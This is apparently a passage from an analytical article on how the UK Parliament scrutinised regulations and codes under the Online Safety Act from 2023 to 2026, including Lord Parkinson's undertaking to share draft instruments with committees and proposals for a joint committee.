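| When | Before the minister uses the power | While the consultation is open | Before formal laying, where possible |
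| If the committee does nothing | The minister must wait, with no time limit | The consultation continues as normal | The minister can lay the instrument |
| If the government does nothing | It cannot lawfully use the power if a House has charged a committee | It breaks a promise, but the consultation can continue | It breaks a promise unless sharing was not possible, but can still lay the instrument |

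The undertakings avoided the risk of indefinite delay by giving committees no power to delay an instrument. Parkinson set no minimum period for committees to consider a draft, so a minister could send one the day before laying it and still keep to the wording of the promise. He also did not promise to share impact assessments or to answer a committee's comments before going ahead. If the government did not share a draft, the committee could complain or question ministers but could not stop the instrument on those grounds.

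In some respects, the undertaking on drafts went further than the amendment. Parkinson did not limit it to the six listed powers, so it could cover other regulations under the Bill, such as those on super-complaints. It also did not require either House to give a committee the task first. Most importantly, it gave committees a chance to comment while ministers could still easily change the text.

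Neither undertaking covered Ofcom's codes of practice. Parkinson said he would "fully expect" committees to look closely at them, but Ofcom consults on the codes, and they are not statutory instruments. A committee could respond to Ofcom's consultation draft, as any member of the public could, but it had no promise of seeing the revised version before the minister laid it before Parliament.

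## Later bills and regulations: the argument from 2023 to 2026

The Online Safety Bill became law on 26 October 2023 with no joint committee to oversee it. On 5 December 2023, the Lords debated the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill*, which gave the Competition and Markets Authority new powers over the largest technology companies. During the debate, Baroness Kidron said she wanted to revisit the joint committee that the pre-legislative committee had proposed.

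### Oversight in the later bills

Baroness Stowell's Amendment 81 to the competition bill, in UK Parliament's fourth list of amendments, would have required the digital regulators to report every year on how the new powers had affected their work. They would have had to tell the relevant committees when a report came out, and reply within two months to anything a committee sent them about it. A relevant committee could be one that either House had charged with the task, or a joint committee if the two Houses had set one up, so the amendment would not have obliged Parliament to create a committee.

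The amendment met Lord Parkinson's objection that statute could not mandate a new committee, because it placed the duties on the regulators and left the Houses free to organise themselves. It would also have required several regulators to report on the same subject, which suited problems that involved more than one of them. But the reports would have covered the previous year, and the amendment did not give committees the early sight of guidance or regulations that Stevenson had wanted from Amendments 110 and 290.

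Stevenson did not sign Amendment 81. Its signatories included Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, who was then on Labour's front bench, and Lord Tyrie, a former chair of the Competition and Markets Authority. The duty did not become law. In the debate on 11 March 2024, a member of the Lords Industry and Regulators Committee praised Stowell's "relentless campaign for improved parliamentary scrutiny" but did not expect her to force a vote. The member also backed Lord Lansley's proposal for time limits on the Secretary of State's approval of the regulator's guidance. Peers had raised a similar concern about stalled codes under clause 39 of the Online Safety Bill.

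The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill raised the question of ministers' power over a third regulator, because it would have let the Secretary of State set strategic priorities for the Information Commissioner, much as clause 153 had done for Ofcom. The bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 general election, and the new Labour government left that power out of its replacement, the Data (Use and Access) Bill.

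During the passage of the Media Bill, which updated broadcasting law in 2024, Stevenson complained that digital policy was scattered across bills and departments. The same complaint was part of the case for a joint committee.

His contribution to the Data (Use and Access) Bill in 2025 fits less easily with his earlier arguments. In the final exchanges between the two Houses, Kidron pressed for AI companies to be open about their use of copyright material. Hansard records Stevenson's view that the right amendment would have let the government bring in the necessary measures by regulation. He acknowledged that it set no timescale and did not rely on consultation, but said that what mattered was "trust in the decision I want to be taken by my Government".

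In 2023 he had criticised a "skeleton Bill" for leaving its substance to regulations that Parliament merely rubber-stamped. The power to make regulations would have had the same weakness unless a committee saw them first, and he did not ask for that in his 2025 speech. He could reasonably reply that the Commons had rejected stronger amendments, so the power was the best compromise left.

### The threshold regulations

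By then Stevenson believed the Parkinson rule had already failed on the first major regulations made under the Online Safety Act. These regulations set the thresholds for category 1, which covers the services with the heaviest duties, and for two lesser categories. Ministers laid them in draft on 16 December 2024, and the Lords debated the *Category 1, Category 2A and Category 2B Threshold Conditions Regulations* on 24 February 2025. Baroness Jones, now the minister for online safety, asked the House to approve them.

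The dispute went back to 19 July 2023, the day Parkinson gave his undertakings, when Baroness Morgan of Cotes defeated the government with an amendment that changed "and" to "or". Ministers had previously needed to define category 1 by both a service's number of users and its functions. The amendment let them use either, so they could include a small suicide forum, for example, because of what it allowed users to do.

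The 2025 regulations made no use of that freedom. A service would enter category 1 in one of two ways:

- It had more than 34 million UK users and a content recommender system, which selects or ranks what users see.
- It had more than 7 million UK users, a recommender system and a function for forwarding or resharing other users' content.

Ofcom had recommended these thresholds in March 2024. It had considered a test based only on functions and other characteristics but discounted it because its research indicated that a service's reach was important to how content spread. Jones said the government had looked for a way to include small, risky services but found none that was workable and robust. She said every regulated service, whatever its size, would still have duties on illegal content and, where relevant, on child safety.

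Clement-Jones moved a regret amendment, which records the House's disapproval without blocking the regulations. Stevenson supported it, in what he called "only my second appearance against my party". He thought the Parkinson rule offered "a way of avoiding this", because the specialist committees could have worked through the problem before the text became final. He said the Government had not implemented that system.

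He had written about it to Jones, who replied that the government had kept to the spirit of the agreement by telling both committees that instruments were on the way. Stevenson disagreed. The committees had received three days' notice before ministers laid the regulations, which he said did "not meet the requirement". Parkinson, from the Conservative front bench, said that Stevenson had shown the rule to be "honoured more in the breach than the observance".

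The dates support Stevenson's account. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published a letter from the Secretary of State, dated Friday 13 December 2024, about a draft instrument under the Act. Ministers laid the threshold regulations the following Monday, so the committee could hardly have met in between, let alone taken evidence.

This is harder to call a breach of what Parkinson had promised, since he had set no minimum period. When Stevenson quoted the undertaking, he told the House that he would skip some reservations, though he read most of them out. Jones could therefore defend the government on the wording, but she had a weaker case on the purpose. Parkinson had given the undertaking so that committees could contribute, and three days gave them almost no chance to do so.

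Seeing the draft earlier might not have changed the result. Ofcom's advice had been public for nine months, so either committee could have examined the case for a size threshold without waiting for the regulations. But neither could have known whether the Secretary of State would accept the advice, or why.

Those reasons were confused. Baroness Penn, a Conservative, quoted a minister who had told a Commons committee on 4 February that the Secretary of State "does not have the power to include" small but risky services. She asked whether the government lacked the power or had chosen not to use it. Jones replied that following Ofcom's advice had been "the Secretary of State's decision". Jones wrote to Kidron on 3 March that the Act did allow a threshold without user numbers. But she said ministers could not delegate the choice of services to Ofcom or to coroners, and a test based on functions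 alone might catch hundreds of small, low-risk services.

A committee could have tested this serious argument by asking Ofcom and outside lawyers to suggest better wording. Instead, peers heard it in pieces, during and after a debate in which they could not amend the regulations. They passed the regret amendment by 86 votes to 55, then approved the regulations.

### Notice to the committees in 2025

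Jones had agreed in the debate to meet Stevenson. On 25 April 2025 she wrote to Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons committee, listing the codes, regulations and statement of priorities due in the coming months, with the parliamentary procedure for most of them. She promised to keep sharing instruments before laying them "where possible", and to tell the committee about related consultations. But she warned that it was "challenging to share these well in advance of laying" because of the way departments develop and finalise them.

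The list was useful because a committee that knows what is coming can plan its evidence. Jones's warning was less convincing, since a department can show a committee a draft before the text is final, and an unfinished draft is easier to change. Ministers have some reason for caution, because a committee might spend weeks on wording that government lawyers later replace. They could reduce that risk by sending an outline of the policy first.

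The Commons committee and the Lords Communications and Digital Committee then acted together without becoming a joint committee. On 21 May they sent a joint letter about scrutiny of the Act's implementation. On 6 June, Jones wrote to the Commons committee, probably in reply, about the scrutiny of draft statutory instruments and related documents under the Act.

Three days later, on 9 June, Feryal Clark, another technology minister, told the Commons that the government was laying the draft super-complaints regulations. A super-complaint lets an expert organisation, such as a charity, report a systemic problem to Ofcom on behalf of users. The regulations set out which organisations qualified and how quickly Ofcom had to respond. 6 June was also a Friday, so again only a weekend passed between the letter and the laying of an instrument.

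Another letter followed on 24 June, which the Commons committee listed as being about instruments under the Act. Two days later the department laid the *Online Safety Act 2023 (Fees Notification) Regulations 2025* under the "made negative" procedure, in which an instrument is signed into law first and Parliament may then annul it.

| Instrument | Letter to the Commons committee | Made, if before laying | Laid | Committee published the letter |
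|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category thresholds | 13 December 2024 | – | 16 December 2024 | 17 December 2024 |
| Super-complaints | 6 June 2025 | – | 9 June 2025 | 11 June 2025 |
| Fees notification | 24 June 2025 | 23 June 2025 | 26 June 2025 | 2 July 2025 |

The letters' titles do not name the instruments, so the table matches them by date. The department may also have sent drafts separately. If the committee first saw the texts in the June letters, the pattern had not changed since December. The fees regulations would be the clearest case, because the committee would have heard of them "before laying" but a day after they were made. In all three cases the committee published the letter only after the instrument had been laid, too late for outside experts to help it comment on a draft.

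Stevenson raised the matter again on 15 July, in the Grand Committee debate on the *Online Safety Super-Complaints Regulations*. He noted that ministers had laid the regulations well after his meeting with Jones. He asked whether there had been time to show them to the select committees, whether doing so had produced anything useful, and if not, when the department would be ready to apply the rule.

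Jones replied that the government had shared the instrument with both committees in advance, but did not say how far in advance or whether they had commented. She called the undertaking "Parkinson's law", but said it was "a caveated law" and "not as emphatic as it might be". She had met the committees' chairs, and officials were still discussing how to proceed, but she did not want "a long extra scrutiny process" to delay important regulations.

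Although her fear of delay had been a good answer to Amendment 290, it did not adequately answer Stevenson's question in July, because the Parkinson rule gave committees no power to delay anything. The government could have shared a draft a month before the planned laying date and still laid it on time, whatever the committees did.

The super-complaints regulations also showed that outsiders could influence a text during public consultation. After the consultation, the government made it easier for new expert organisations to qualify and dropped a requirement to notify Ofcom before making a complaint. A select committee could have responded to that consultation, and Parkinson's first undertaking was meant to encourage it to do so. His second undertaking would have let the committee check whether ministers had answered the criticisms.

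After ministers laid the regulations, the Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee drew them to the special attention of the House and questioned whether Ofcom had the resources for the work. Stevenson thanked the committee for four or five pages of analysis, more than an instrument usually receives. But by then Parliament could only approve or reject the text, so the committee's report did not fill the gap he had described.

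### Labour's answer on a joint committee

In the February debate, Kidron had asked Jones to support a committee of both Houses on digital regulation. "Our regulators are failing," she said, and she thought nobody was left to speak for users or for the Act. In her letter of 3 March, Jones accepted that there was "merit in such a committee", but she saw "risks of duplication" and considered it a matter for both Houses to agree.

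This was friendlier than the Conservative government's reply in 2022 but led to the same result. It was also consistent with the amendment Jones had signed in opposition, which provided for a joint committee only if the Houses chose to create one. However, the duplication argument had become harder to sustain, because the Commons and Lords committees were already writing to ministers together and a minister was sending both of them letters about the same regulations. A joint committee with shared members could have reduced that duplication.

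The *Protection of Children Codes of Practice* debate of 30 October 2025 showed how late the House could be in debating a subject. In May, while Ofcom's children's codes were before Parliament, Clement-Jones had tabled a motion regretting weaknesses in them. The codes took effect on 25 July, three months before the House debated his motion.

Lord Russell of Liverpool, a crossbench peer and member of the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, raised the idea of a joint committee again in the debate. He recalled that peers had "fought in vain" for one during the passage of the Act. He wanted Parliament to have a regular dialogue with Ofcom, "away from the limelight" if necessary, so that it could understand the regulator's difficulties and help with them. He was uncomfortable criticising Ofcom without knowing all the facts.

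Stevenson had mainly wanted committees to examine texts before they took effect, whereas Russell wanted a continuing relationship with the people who wrote them. Private meetings might make Ofcom more candid, but they would do less for public accountability, and a committee that grew close to the regulator might become less willing to challenge it. But Russell's concern about evidence was well founded, because in the February debate peers had accused Ofcom of ignoring the Act in a chamber where Ofcom could not reply.

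He also gave an example of scrutiny that partly worked. The Home Office had just revoked regulations on reporting child sexual abuse material because the online portal for the reports was not ready. The scrutiny committee found the department's explanation inadequate, and the department agreed to write a better one. This improved the information available to Parliament but did not improve the policy.

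The new minister called scrutiny by the existing committees "absolutely essential" and said it was for the House to decide whether to set up the committee Russell wanted.

Ministers still dealt with those committees by letter, including on codes, which the Parkinson rule did not cover. In June 2026 the Commons committee published correspondence involving Onwurah and the minister Kanishka Narayan about Ofcom's new measure on intimate images. According to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026), the amended code was subject to the usual 40 days of parliamentary scrutiny.

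### Powers to amend the Act by regulation

In early 2026, the government proposed two powers that would let ministers make far larger changes by statutory instrument. England and Fox (2026), researchers at the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, analysed both that March in *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny*. They accepted that the aims might have broad support but objected to the method.

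The first proposal was an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. It would have let ministers change any provision of the Online Safety Act to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI to commit or assist the serious offences listed in the Act. The government wanted to bring chatbots and similar tools under the Act, which covered them only if they formed part of a search engine or a service on which users share content. England and Fox pointed out that the wording went much further than that. Ministers could also have used it to create criminal offences, impose fees or give themselves further powers, and those powers might have been subject to a weaker parliamentary procedure.

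The second was an amendment to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill. The Lords had voted to require social media platforms to keep out children under 16. The government instead offered a power to restrict children's access to any internet service or feature that ministers specified. Ministers would also choose the age limit, the kind of restriction and the means of enforcement. They could, for example, ban younger children from one app and set a night-time curfew on another.

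The government introduced the AI power at Report stage in the Lords, after the bill had finished its main stages in the Commons, and the children's power when the Commons was already considering the Lords' changes. MPs therefore could not examine either power in committee.

The government argued that it was still consulting on children's use of social media and wanted to act on the results "within months, not years". England and Fox replied that Parliament can pass a short bill within weeks, and that ministers should settle the policy before asking for the power. Speed was a better argument for the AI power, since new products can appear faster than Parliament can pass bills. But it was still unclear why the power had to extend to the whole Act, or why Parliament could not apply the existing duties to AI services directly.

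It was also unclear whether the Parkinson rule would have covered both powers. Parkinson's undertaking covered regulations under the Online Safety Bill. The AI power would have gone into the Online Safety Act, so committees would have had a strong claim to see draft regulations early. The children's power was in a different bill, so a minister could have argued that the promise did not apply. If the practice of 2024 and 2025 had continued, the committees might have received even regulations that rewrote the Act only days before ministers laid them.

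England and Fox proposed changing how Parliament scrutinises all secondary legislation. A parliamentary committee would first sort instruments by importance. Minor ones would pass much as they do now. Those that made major policy would go to a new Regulatory Scrutiny Committee in the Commons, which could question ministers and take evidence before the House voted. MPs still could not amend the instrument, but they could amend the motion to approve it. For instance, they might approve an age limit on condition that the government exempted educational services.

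This would give MPs more influence than the Parkinson rule, because ministers would have to respond to a condition the House had voted for. A government with a majority could still defeat it. The proposed committee would also be less specialised than the one Stevenson wanted, and as a Commons body it would exclude the peers who had done most of the detailed work on online safety. Ofcom's codes, which are not statutory instruments, would need a separate arrangement.
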